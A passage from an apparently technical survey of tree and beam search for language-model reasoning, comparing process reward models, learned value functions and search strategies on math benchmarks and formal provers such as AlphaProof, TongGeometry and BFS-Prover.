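| One answer without working | 7.3% |
| One answer with written steps | 4% |
| Most common answer among 100 written solutions | 9% |
| At least one correct answer among 100 written solutions | 49% |
| Tree search, beam width 1 | 45% |
| Tree search, beam width 5 | 74% |

About 60% of the single written solutions had already failed after the first step, which early pruning is meant to prevent. The wider beam also did much better than the 49% figure, even though that figure depends on a perfect way to pick the correct answer out of 100.

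However, the Game of 24 is a favourable test for beam search because the tree has only three levels, and after one or two operations, judging a state is almost the same task as solving it. Early steps in a long argument are harder to judge.

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, combined the model's judgement with its log-probability. Their score for a partial solution with steps s₁, …, s_t is the product, over all its steps, of

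P(s_i)^λ · C(s_i)^(1−λ).

P is the probability that the model writes the step, given the problem and the earlier steps. C is the model's confidence that the step is correct. To measure C, Xie and colleagues showed the model the solution so far, asked a multiple-choice question about the latest step, and used the probability of the option meaning "correct". They set the weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1, to 0.5, so each factor is the square root of P × C. A step with P = 0.6 and C = 0.2 then contributes about 0.35, while one with P = 0.3 and C = 0.9 contributes about 0.52. The second step ranks higher even though the model is half as likely to write it.

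Xie and colleagues also add randomness to the pruning. Their search draws K partial solutions without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(E/τ), where E is the score. As τ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary beam search, which always keeps the K best. They halved τ after every step, so the search explores more at the start and favors high scores more strongly later.

They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote each step as a line of Python. Accuracy rose from 72.0% for a single ordinary solution to 80.2% with the search. Scoring with P alone gave 77.1% and with C alone 74.5%, so each half of the score contains information that the other lacks. The gain was 5.5 percentage points for solutions with fewer than seven steps and 9.8 points for those with nine or more, as one would expect if the search works by stopping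 errors from accumulating.

But the search used about 27,700 tokens per problem, while a vote among independent samples reached 80.4% with 7,400. Xie and colleagues then ran a smaller search with Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, generating two candidates per partial solution instead of 16. It solved 46.1% of the GSM8K problems with 12,600 tokens each, against 41.8% for voting with 13,900. On two sets of commonsense questions, which need fewer steps, it scored 0.4 points lower than voting.

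A model that judges its own work may rate a wrong step highly for the same reason it wrote the step. Xie and colleagues found wrong solutions that scored well because they looked plausible, and correct ones that scored badly because their variables were poorly named. One remedy is to train a separate model to judge the steps.

### Training a process reward model

A process reward model (PRM) learns from solutions whose steps are labeled individually. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, with "neutral" covering steps that were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. The labelers stopped at the first wrong step in each solution, which limited the cost.

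Lightman and colleagues mostly chose to label solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made labelling 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

The trained process reward model (PRM) estimates the probability that each step is correct and scores a solution by multiplying these probabilities. The solutions it selected from many complete candidates were correct on 78.2% of 500 competition problems, clearly better than those selected by voting or by a model trained only on final answers. This best-of-N test showed that a learned model can identify good finished solutions, but not whether its scores are good enough to prune unfinished ones.

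*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoided the cost of human labels by the method already described, in which a language model completes the solution several times from each step. The step gets either a hard label (1 if any completion reaches the known answer, 0 otherwise) or a soft label (the fraction of completions that reach it).

Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls, and divides the rest equally between 2 bags, so each bag holds 9 rolls. A model's solution contains the false step 48 − 30 = 28, and the model finishes the solution eight times from there. Seven attempts continue to 28 ÷ 2 = 14, and one corrects the mistake and reaches 9. The soft label for the false step is 1/8, which is appropriately low. The hard label is 1, the same as for the correct step 48 − 30 = 18.

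More completions make hard labels more likely to mark a mistaken step as correct. If the model repairs a certain mistake one time in ten, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is 1 − 0.9^N, or 34% with four completions and 57% with eight. More completions only make the soft label more precise. Wang, Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they judged 160 steps themselves and compared the labels with their judgements. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones. Even so, PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, and the team used hard labels with eight completions because hard labels were easier to train on.

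The procedure labelled about 440,000 solutions. The resulting PRM was tested on 256 solutions per problem from a DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters. It picked a correct solution for 47.0% of the same 500 competition problems, and weighting votes by its scores gave 48.1%, both modest gains over the 45.4% from voting alone. In another test by Wang, Li and colleagues, the PRM did better than one trained on the 800,000 human labels. They attribute this to their larger dataset and to the human labels describing solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the models they tested.

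Similar labelling methods are still common. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) uses the hard rule with five completions. In software testing, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that people agreed with 404 of 450 labels derived from completions. A second language model can write the labels instead. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this for questions that require looking up documents, and reports 84% agreement with people on a sample of 50 solutions.

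*LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each written step with a line of Lean and labels the step by whether Lean, an exact checker, accepts that line. A PRM trained on these labels can then score ordinary prose during a search. However, errors in the translation to Lean can make the labels wrong. In one example, a solution correctly uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the Lean version refers to the library theorem in the wrong form, so a sound step gets a negative label.

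### One round of the search

The baker's problem can also show how a PRM guides a beam. Suppose the beam width is 2 and the beam contains two first steps:

- A: there are 4 × 12 = 48 rolls.
- B: if the baker sold none, each bag would hold 4 × 12 ÷ 2 = 24 rolls.

The proposal model writes two continuations of each, and the PRM scores the new step. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | New step | Invented score |
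|---|---|---|
| A1 | 48 − 30 = 18 rolls are left | 0.94 |
| A2 | 48 − 30 = 28 rolls are left | 0.10 |
| B1 | The 30 sold rolls take 15 from each bag, so 24 − 15 = 9 | 0.75 |
| B2 | Subtracting the bag from the sold rolls gives 30 − 24 = 6 | 0.15 |

The search keeps A1 and B1. B1 is complete, and in the next round A1 becomes 18 ÷ 2 = 9, so both solutions give the same answer. A2 would have led to 14, a plausible answer, and the last line of that solution would have had no visible error.

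*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that a PRM has to make two kinds of comparison here. A1 and A2 share a beginning, so ranking them only requires comparing their next steps. Ranking B1 against A2 also requires scores that are comparable across different approaches. The paper therefore trains its model to estimate the probability of reaching the correct answer from each partial solution, so that all the scores are on one scale.

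How a PRM is trained greatly affects the search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several training methods using the same proposal model, a beam width of 4, and up to 12 continuations per partial solution. With 12 continuations and the larger of two PRMs, the paper's method beats training only on final answers by 4.9 points on both test sets. A PRM trained on automatically generated step labels does much worse than either. Step labels therefore don't guarantee a better search, and training on final answers alone can produce a useful PRM.

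The same approach can extend to tasks without a single correct answer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model uses a list of criteria to rate partial responses from 0 to 100 by how good the complete response could become. Beam search with these ratings usually beat writing a response directly, and larger budgets helped in every setting. But beam search did worse than no search with one eight-billion-parameter model on science questions.

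### Value functions that need no steps

Steps are hard to define in a reasoning model's output. A single response may contain hundreds of line breaks, some in the middle of a thought, and labelling every line with several completions would take a great deal of compute. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by training a value function that can score a solution at any token.

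The researchers started with about 50,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, they sampled 14 solutions in total from four DeepSeek models of different sizes. They cut each solution at four random points and had the smallest model finish it once from each point, which gave 56 completions per problem. They labelled each completion correct, incorrect or unfinished, and removed problems the model never solved. The final dataset has 2.5 million reasoning traces on 45,000 problems.

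The value function has 1.5 billion parameters and learns to predict the label from every point in a completion. One completion provides many training examples, because the text after each point is a sample of how the model continues from there. The predicted probability of "correct" is the score. Unlike Math-Shepherd, the method needs only one completion from each point, because training averages over millions of examples.

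With a budget of N generations, the search works as follows:

1. Sample N blocks of up to 4,096 tokens from the problem.
2. Score each partial solution at the end of its block, and keep the N/2 with the highest scores.
3. Sample two new blocks from each unfinished solution in the beam.
4. Repeat stages 2 and 3 until all the solutions in the beam are complete.
5. Choose the final answer by a weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer.

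With larger budgets, several smaller searches run in parallel, and the final vote pools their solutions. (Wang and colleagues call the number of blocks per partial solution the "beam width", but in the terms used here, the width is N/2.) A solution has at most 16,384 tokens, or four blocks, so the value function runs at most four times per solution. They estimate that this adds about 0.024% to the compute needed to generate the text, and that a search with budget N uses about as much compute as N independent samples.

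In one example, a lottery player picks four of ten numbers and wins a prize by matching at least two of the four drawn. A block that omitted the case of exactly three matches, then became muddled when its totals didn't add up, scored 0.009. A block that subtracted the chances of zero and one match and reached the right answer scored 0.996. Subtler errors are harder to detect. In another problem, a block that started from a misreading of the question but was coherent from there still scored 0.337.

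Wang and colleagues tested the search on 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT, two American school competitions. The proposal model, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, solves 19.4% of the problems in a single attempt.

| Method, with N = 256 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the value function, no search | 43.2% |
| Search with the value function, then a weighted vote | 45.7% |
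| Search with Math-Shepherd's PRM, then a weighted vote | 41.6% |
| Search with a PRM by Zhang and colleagues, then a weighted vote | 40.2% |

Best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring solution, was less accurate than the weighted vote at every budget tested. Search brought no similar benefit when it also returned only the highest-scoring solution, so a final vote is an essential part of the method.

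In the same table, 3.5 of the six points gained over majority voting come from using the value function to weight the votes, and only 2.5, or about three problems in 120, come from using it to prune the search. The uncertainties are about one point either way, so the contribution of pruning is small but probably real. A further experiment also suggests that pruning helps, because accuracy fell when the search chose blocks at random but kept the weighted final vote.

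Both PRMs have seven billion parameters, more than four times as many as the value function, yet searching with them was only slightly better than plain voting. Wang and colleagues suspect that these PRMs were not trained on such long solutions. This supports their case for learning from complete reasoning traces, but also means that a scoring model may need retraining for each new kind of proposal model.

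The search also beat majority voting with larger proposal models, though not on every test. With a seven-billion-parameter model and N = 128, it scored 56.4%, against 50.5% for majority voting. With 14 billion parameters and N = 64, the gap was smaller, at 61.0% against 59.6%, and on AIME 2025 the search lost by 59.6% to 67.0%. The value function was trained only on completions by the smallest model, and the larger models' solutions may be unlike that training data.

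Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens, and 4,096 worked best at every budget they compared. Smaller blocks would let the search drop a mistake sooner, but accuracy declined, which counts against the simplest version of the argument for early pruning. The search seems to do better when it prunes only after there is enough text to judge a whole approach.

Part of the benefit may also come from avoiding solutions that never finish. Up to half of the small model's ordinary responses hit the length limit, and the search cut the average length from 12,793 tokens to 11,219. Since the value function learned to treat unfinished solutions as failures, it can score a direct approach higher than a rambling one even if neither contains an error.

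### Replacing weak solutions with branches from strong ones

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, describe Gambit, a newer system that also waits before relying on its scores. It generates 256 solutions in parallel. At the end of each paragraph, a very small network scores the reasoning so far from the proposal model's internal state. At regular intervals, Gambit stops the 16 solutions with the lowest average scores and starts 16 new branches from those with the highest. It branches only from solutions with at least 12,000 tokens, because early scores are unreliable. Gambit then takes a weighted vote among the finished solutions.

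Continuing from a good partial solution can make a correct answer much more likely. On one hard AIME problem, Yang and colleagues paused 64 solutions halfway and sampled 64 continuations of the one with the highest score. Of these, 87.5% were correct, compared with 6.2% of independent samples. On another problem, accuracy rose from 1.6% to 39.1%. These are selected examples, and the average gains are much smaller.

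They compared Gambit with majority voting over 256 solutions and with STEP, an earlier method that uses the same scoring network to stop weak solutions but doesn't replace them. On HMMT 2024, the results were:

| Proposal model | Majority vote | STEP | Gambit | Tokens saved by Gambit compared with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 50.8% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | 55.8% | 63.3% | 65.6% | 64% |
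| Phi-4, 14 billion | 56.7% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 68% |

For the two smaller models, STEP provides most of the improvement, and branching adds two or three points. Gambit did best on HMMT 2024. On AIME 2025 with the Qwen model, Gambit scored 90.0% and voting scored 86.7%, a difference of one problem in 30.

Beam search reduces token use more consistently than it improves accuracy. A new branch reuses everything its parent has written, so the model only has to generate the rest. With Phi-4, Gambit was 0.8 to 2.5 points more accurate than voting on all five test sets, and it used 48% to 68% fewer tokens. When a proposal model already solves most of the problems it can, the stronger argument for beam search may be that it reaches about the same accuracy with about half the tokens or fewer.

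## The case for a learned value function

A proposal model's probability for a step measures how typical that step is in the current position, not how much closer it brings the search to a solution. Supporters of learned value functions argue that a search therefore needs a second estimate, learned from the outcomes of earlier searches, to decide which partial solutions deserve more computing time.

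Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes illustrates the difference. It shows that for any number n there is a prime larger than n. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) gives the example of a Lean tactic that defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Every number from 2 to n divides n!, so none of them divides n! + 1, and p must be larger than n. After this tactic, the rest of the proof is routine. A language model might still give it a lower probability than a general simplification command, which appears in far more proofs but achieves nothing here. A good value function would rate the state after this tactic as only a few tactics from the end.

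Early provers often worked without such an estimate. Citing GPT-f, OpenAI's 2020 prover, Zhang, Song and colleagues explain in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) that researchers used log-probability because they could not directly measure how useful a step was. HyperTree Proof Search (2022) trained a critic, another name for a value function, alongside its proposal model and used both in a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The idea came from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. HyperTree Proof Search solved 41.0% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in formal languages, compared with 36.6% for a later version of GPT-f that learned repeatedly from its own proofs. The systems differed in much more than the critic, so the gap doesn't measure what the critic added.

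### How AlphaProof searches

In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, Hubert and colleagues treat proving as a single-player game. A state consists of the known facts and the goals that Lean displays. Each tactic brings a reward of −1, and the return from a state is the sum of the rewards until the proof is complete. If a proof needs five more tactics, the return is −5. The value function therefore estimates the number of tactics left, expressed as a negative number.

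Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need a proof. The return is then that of the hardest subgoal, not the sum over subgoals, which rewards balanced splits. Two subgoals that need four tactics each give a return of −4, while subgoals that need seven and one give −7, although both proofs have eight tactics after the split.

The search tree has OR nodes, where only one tactic has to work, and AND nodes, where the search has to prove every subgoal.

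A single neural network with three billion parameters guides the search. One part processes the state, and two others use its output, one to generate six candidate tactics and the other to estimate the state's value. In each simulation, or round of the MCTS, the search runs the six tactics for the newly reached state in Lean, discards the invalid ones, and merges those that lead to the same state. It then passes the value estimate back up the path, so it can evaluate a state without finishing a proof.

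At an OR node s, the search chooses the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

The terms are as follows:

- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken tactic a from s, and the sum adds up these counts for all the tactics at s.
- π(a | s) is the proposal model's probability for the tactic. The temperature τ flattens the differences between probabilities.
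- Q(s, a) = γ^(−V(s, a) − 1), where V(s, a) is the current estimate of the return and γ is 0.99. A tactic that finishes the proof has Q = 1, one that begins a five-tactic proof has Q ≈ 0.96, and one that begins a 50-tactic proof has Q ≈ 0.61.
- c(s) = 0.001 + ln((N(s) + 3,201) / 3,200), where N(s) is the number of visits to s. It sets the weight of exploration, and grows as the visits accumulate.

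The first term favors tactics that seem close to a proof, and the second favors neglected ones. With the constants that Hubert and colleagues published in a supplement, the model's probability has very little influence on this choice. They set τ to 200, so a tactic with probability 0.5 gets a factor of 0.997, and one with probability 0.001 gets 0.966. The proposal model determines which tactics enter the tree, but after that their ranking depends almost entirely on value estimates and visit counts. AlphaGeometry's beam does nearly the opposite, ranking by log-probability alone.

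Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times and always chosen tactic A, which seems to begin a five-tactic proof. A's total is about 0.96, nearly all of it from Q. Tactic B is untried, so AlphaProof starts it at the network's estimate for the current state minus a penalty of 32. If that estimate is −6, B starts at −38 and has Q ≈ 0.69. B's exploration term has grown to about 0.32, if we treat the flattened probability as 1, so B's total is 1.01 and the search now tries it. After only 50 visits, B's total would have been 0.81, and the search would have stayed with A.

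At an AND node, the formula uses 1 − Q instead of Q. This directs the search to the unproved subgoal that looks hardest, because work on the easier ones is wasted if that one has no proof. The node then passes back the lowest value among its subgoals, in line with the definition of the return.

The right tactic may not be among the first six the model proposes. AlphaProof therefore uses progressive sampling, which samples six more whenever n(s) ≤ 0.01 · N(s)^0.6, where n(s) is the number of batches so far and N(s) is the number of visits to the state. A state gets its second batch after about 2,150 visits and its third after about 6,800. The extra proposals go only to states that the search visits heavily, which an ordinary beam can't do because it extends each state once.

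AlphaProof never commits to a step during a search. AlphaZero has to choose a move in a board game and continue from there, but a proof has no opponent, so AlphaProof can keep one tree for the whole attempt and return to any part of it. Other provers have adopted much of this design. *Aristotle*, for example, describes an MCTS in which one model supplies both the tactics and the values, with a short marker in the prompt to indicate which to produce.

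### Learning from proofs and disproofs

AlphaProof's network first learned from general text and code, then from about 300,000 pairs of states and tactics in Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs. That is very little data for a system of this size. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, producing many versions of each, for a total of about 80 million formal statements.

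Many translations were wrong. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator was correct 60% of the time. But a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that is either provable or not, so AlphaProof could practise on it. The system randomly chose whether each attempt would try to prove or disprove a statement, and it prioritized statements that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. The budget for an attempt started at 250 simulations and rose by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000.

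Each success provided training data for both parts of the network. The proposal part learned to predict the tactic used at each state, and the value part learned to predict the return from there. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the translation took about 100,000 more.

AlphaProof didn't train on failed attempts, so its value function learned to estimate proof length only from states that had a proof. It may therefore give an optimistic estimate for a dead end that resembles the middle of a short proof. The exploration term offers some protection by eventually moving the search away from a branch that has been visited many times without producing a proof.

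Training greatly reduced how much search AlphaProof needed. The final network solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't solve that many even with far more simulations. Both parts of the network had improved by then, so this result doesn't show which improvement mattered more.

### More search, and training on one problem

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on a corrected version of miniF2F, formal-imo (258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry), and 189 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest.

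| Compute per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing the search from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360 or about eight and a half doublings, adds 10.5 percentage points on formal-imo, or about 1.2 points per doubling. The gain varies widely by subject. Hubert and colleagues report that the solve rate rose from 38.6% to 61.3% in number theory, but only from 11.2% to 13.5% in combinatorics. More search helps little when the network rarely proposes the right tactics or can't recognise progress.

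Test-time reinforcement learning changes the network instead. For each hard problem, Gemini generates variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. Further rounds of generation build on the most promising variants until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then repeats its training procedure on these variants and the original problem to produce a specialist version of the network. The network can often prove simple variants from the start, and learning from those proofs can help it prove harder ones.

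The largest budget, 500 TPU-days, is 1,000 times the 12 TPU-hours of the longest search. It adds 14.6 points on formal-imo, though combinatorics still reached only 20.3%. The gain is about 1.5 points per doubling of the budget, slightly more than search alone gave at smaller budgets. There is no result for search alone at 500 TPU-days, so it's hard to say how much of the gain required training.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after people had translated them into Lean, with two to three days of test-time training for each. One was the sixth problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones. It disproved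 99% of them on the first problem and 98% on the second, but just 7% on the sixth.

These results show that a prover with a value function can be very strong, but not that it needs one. Hubert and colleagues report no version of AlphaProof without a value function, and test-time training updates the proposals and the value estimates together.

### TongGeometry's direct test

TongGeometry, a geometry system from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, uses two language models. One proposes auxiliary constructions, and the other estimates how many steps remain in each direction the search could take. A deduction engine then looks for a proof, much as in AlphaGeometry.

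Zhang and colleagues generated the training data with a separate, large tree search. They used statistics from 196 olympiad problems to guide the choice of constructions, and ran the search for 30 days on 10,368 processor cores. It found 6.7 billion theorems whose proofs need auxiliary constructions. Ten of these were submitted to competitions, and three were selected for a Beijing contest or shortlisted for an American one.

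The proofs also supply the labels for the second model. For example, a generated proof with four auxiliary points shows how many constructions remain after the first, second and third. AlphaProof's labels come from complete proofs too.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with and without the value model on IMO-AG-30 and on MO-TG-225, their own set of 225 olympiad problems.

| System | IMO-AG-30 | MO-TG-225 |
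|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | 74 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 102 |
| TongGeometry's engine alone | 18 | 101 |
| TongGeometry without the value model | 28 | 177 |
| TongGeometry | 30 | 183 |

On IMO-AG-30, the engine alone solves 18 problems, the proposal model adds ten, and the value model adds two more. On the larger set, the proposal model adds 76 and the value model adds six. The value model therefore accounts for about a sixth of the learned models' contribution on IMO-AG-30 and about a fourteenth on the larger set. The value model's gains could be partly luck, since each score appears to come from a single run.

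However, the two extra Olympiad problems were the sixth problems of 2000 and 2008, which Zhang and colleagues consider the hardest in the set. If a search finds most solutions quickly, a better ranking can only help with the rest. The comparison also used the same modest hardware, 32 processor cores and one consumer Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, so the extra problems were worth the time spent running a second model.

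The full system solved every problem in IMO-AG-30 within 38 minutes on that machine. The same paper reports that AlphaGeometry needed 246 cores and four larger graphics cards to finish within 90 minutes. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, also reports the perfect score. But much of this efficiency comes from the engine, which by itself solves about as many problems in MO-TG-225 as the full AlphaGeometry system. That test set also favours TongGeometry, because it comes from the same pool of olympiad problems that guided the data generation, though none of them were in the training data.

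Zhang and colleagues found that TongGeometry still fails on problems that need several related constructions in sequence. They suspect that the training data contains too few such problems. These failures fit the theory poorly, since an estimate of the remaining distance should help most on long sequences. ByteDance's developers dropped a similar estimate from Seed-Geometry because of its errors.

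### A strong prover without a value function

If most of the benefit comes from the proposals, researchers might do better to improve the proposal model and leave out the value function altogether. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, make this case for formal proof. They argue that proofs are less suited to value functions than board games are. A game always ends in a result, but an unsuccessful proof attempt can continue forever, so it is difficult to judge whether an unfinished one is making progress. A separate value model also roughly doubles the number of model calls. (AlphaProof avoids much of this cost, as its two parts share the work of reading the state.)

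BFS-Prover, which ByteDance developed, uses best-first search. The score of a state is

[log p(a₀ | s₀) + … + log p(a_{L−1} | s_{L−1})] / L^α,

where a₀, …, a_{L−1} are the tactics on the path to the state, s₀, …, s_{L−1} are the states in which the model proposed them, and L is the number of tactics. The exponent α controls how far the search compensates for length. Consider a path of two tactics with probability 0.3 each, and another of eight tactics with probability 0.6 each. With α = 0, their scores are −2.41 and −4.09, so the short path comes first. With α = 0.5, the setting in the main test, they are −1.70 and −1.45, and the long path comes first.

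Most of the effort went into training the proposal model. Starting with about 900,000 formal statements without proofs, Xin and colleagues ran ten rounds of the following procedure:

1. Search for proofs using only the tactics that the model considers most probable. Set aside the statements this proves, and don't train on their proofs, because the model already handles them well.
2. Search for proofs of the remaining statements with randomly sampled tactics, and add the successful ones to the training data.
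3. Train a new model on all the collected proofs. If a round yields few new proofs, train the existing model on pairs of tactics instead, so that it learns to prefer a tactic from a successful proof to one that caused an error in Lean.

The average proof had 10.2 tactics in one early round and 16.7 in a later one. The searches in these rounds used α = 0, with no correction for length. A better proposal model was enough to make longer proofs reachable, because it gives each correct tactic a higher probability.

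Xin and colleagues compared the result with three other provers on miniF2F. Each prover's budget is the maximum number of tactics it may generate per problem.

| Prover | Search | Value function | Budget | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MCTS | No | 0.2 million | 63.5% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Best-first | Yes | 4.9 million | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | Best-first | Yes | 1.9 million | 68.4% |
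| BFS-Prover | Best-first | No | 2.5 million | 70.8% |

Combining searches with three values of α raised BFS-Prover's score to 73.0%.

The only prover in the table that uses MCTS has no value function, so the table doesn't test the combination used in AlphaProof. BFS-Prover also had 12 times that prover's budget, but this doesn't explain the result, because BFS-Prover already solved 65.0% with 64 attempts per problem, or at most 76,800 tactics. The two provers that do have value functions are a more relevant comparison. BFS-Prover beat one with half that prover's budget and the other with about 30% more, not counting the compute used to run their value functions. But all these provers had different training data and proposal models, so the comparison shows that a prover can be competitive without a value function, not that a value function doesn't help.

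The final round of training on Lean errors raised the score at the full budget only slightly, from 70.4% to 70.8%, although the results of smaller searches varied by three to four points. More search brought steady but diminishing gains, from 65.0% with 64 attempts to 70.8% with 2,048, or about 1.2 points each time the number of attempts doubled.

### What the successor changed

*Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes BFS-Prover-V2, which also has no value function. The researchers expanded the collection of statements to about three million and changed the training in two ways.

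The first is a filter on individual tactics: BFS-Prover-V2 learns only from those in the middle of the probability range. Its developers had noticed that the most probable tactics in successful proofs were usually obvious steps that taught the model nothing new. The least probable were seldom brilliant and often needlessly complicated. This partly supports using log-probability as a score, since it suggests that surprising but decisive steps, like Euclid's, are uncommon in this kind of proof.

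The second change deals with stagnation. After many rounds, the model settles into a few styles of proof. The developers then use it to solve all the earlier problems again, which often gives shorter proofs. They keep only the most informative steps and train a fresh model on them. The new model does worse at first, but it explores more widely and soon overtakes the old one.

The third addition is a planner, the general reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which works during the search. It breaks the theorem into a list of intermediate statements. Several copies of the prover work on the first statement in parallel, and once one of them proves it, they all move on to the next. Each proved statement becomes a known fact for the rest of the proof. If the provers get stuck, the planner receives the statements proved so far and writes a new plan, often with smaller steps.

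| Version | miniF2F |
|---|---|
| BFS-Prover, 7 billion parameters | 73.0% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 82.4% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | 86.1% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters, with the planner | 95.1% |

These scores combine the results of many searches, without a fixed budget. Better training added 9.4 points at the same model size, a larger model added 3.7, and the planner added 9.0. No value function has shown an effect of that size in a direct comparison here. However, the planner partly replaces a value function. In a long proof, a value function helps the search by estimating the distance to the end. A plan shortens that distance, so log-probability only has to guide the search to the next intermediate statement.

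BFS-Prover-V2 also uses a length setting of 2.0. If this is the exponent α in the earlier formula, the score strongly favors deeper paths. The two paths in the example would score −0.60 and −0.06, and the longer of two paths with the same average log-probability per tactic would always rank higher. When a search succeeds, this preference for extending existing paths may be part of the reason, along with the model's probabilities.

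The small gap between BFS-Prover-V2's 95.1% on miniF2F and AlphaProof's 96.3% with two TPU-minutes doesn't show that the value function makes no difference. AlphaProof's version of the benchmark had corrected statements, the budgets aren't comparable, and both scores are near the ceiling. AlphaProof also has results on past Olympiad and Putnam problems, where there is more room for improvement, but BFS-Prover-V2 does not.

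On the available evidence, the proposal model accounts for much more of the progress than the value function. TongGeometry's comparison and the nine-point gain from retraining BFS-Prover both support this. However, these tests may underestimate the value function because they can miss its effect on training. AlphaProof used its value function to find the proofs from which its proposal model learned. If better guidance led to harder proofs, some of the proposal model's improvement is due to the value function, and removing the value function only after training would not reveal this. Training two provers from the same starting point with the same compute, one with a value function and one without, could settle the question.

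### Using the estimates well

A value function's usefulness also depends on how the search divides its budget. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) studied this with written solutions, where no exact checker is available during the search. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on GSM8K and the Game of 24, and trained a value function on solutions sampled from the model. With a standard AlphaZero-style search, accuracy fell when the budget became large.

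The trees of failed searches show that the search concentrated on a few steps. It chose its next step largely by visit count, so steps favoured early kept getting more visits, while promising alternatives remained almost unexplored. A larger search budget made the imbalance worse.

Their method, ReSCALE, adapts Gumbel AlphaZero, an earlier variant of AlphaZero, to text. It changes how the search chooses the next line of the solution:

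1. Give each candidate line the score g + log p, where p is its probability and g is a random number from a Gumbel distribution. Keep the M candidates with the highest scores. This is equivalent to drawing M different candidates at random according to their probabilities.
2. Divide the simulations equally among the candidates.
3. Add a term for the value estimate, and discard the half with the lowest totals.
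4. Repeat the last two stages until one candidate remains, then add it to the solution and start again from there.

With eight candidates and 24 simulations, sequential halving runs three rounds of eight simulations. Each candidate gets one simulation in the first round, each of the four survivors gets two in the second, and each of the last two gets four in the third. This guarantees that every candidate is simulated at least once and that the final choice is between the two with the most simulations.

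The value term is (50 + n) · v, where v is the estimated value and n is the highest visit count among the candidates. After one visit each, an advantage of 0.1 in v adds 5.1 to the total, enough to outweigh a probability ratio of about 160 to 1. The search uses the probabilities to select which lines to consider, then chooses among them largely by value, as in AlphaProof.

| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game of 24, AlphaZero-style | Game of 24, ReSCALE |
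|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

Both searches used the same proposal model and value function, so the 4.8-point gap on GSM8K at the large budget comes only from how they allocated their simulations. ReSCALE has no advantage at small budgets. Picking the best of 32 independent solutions with the same value function scored 53.4% with about 3,500 tokens per problem. The AlphaZero-style search did no better at the large budget of 16,000 to 18,000 tokens. On the Game of 24, best-of-32 reached only 54.1%, so even the flawed AlphaZero-style search was well worth the compute there.

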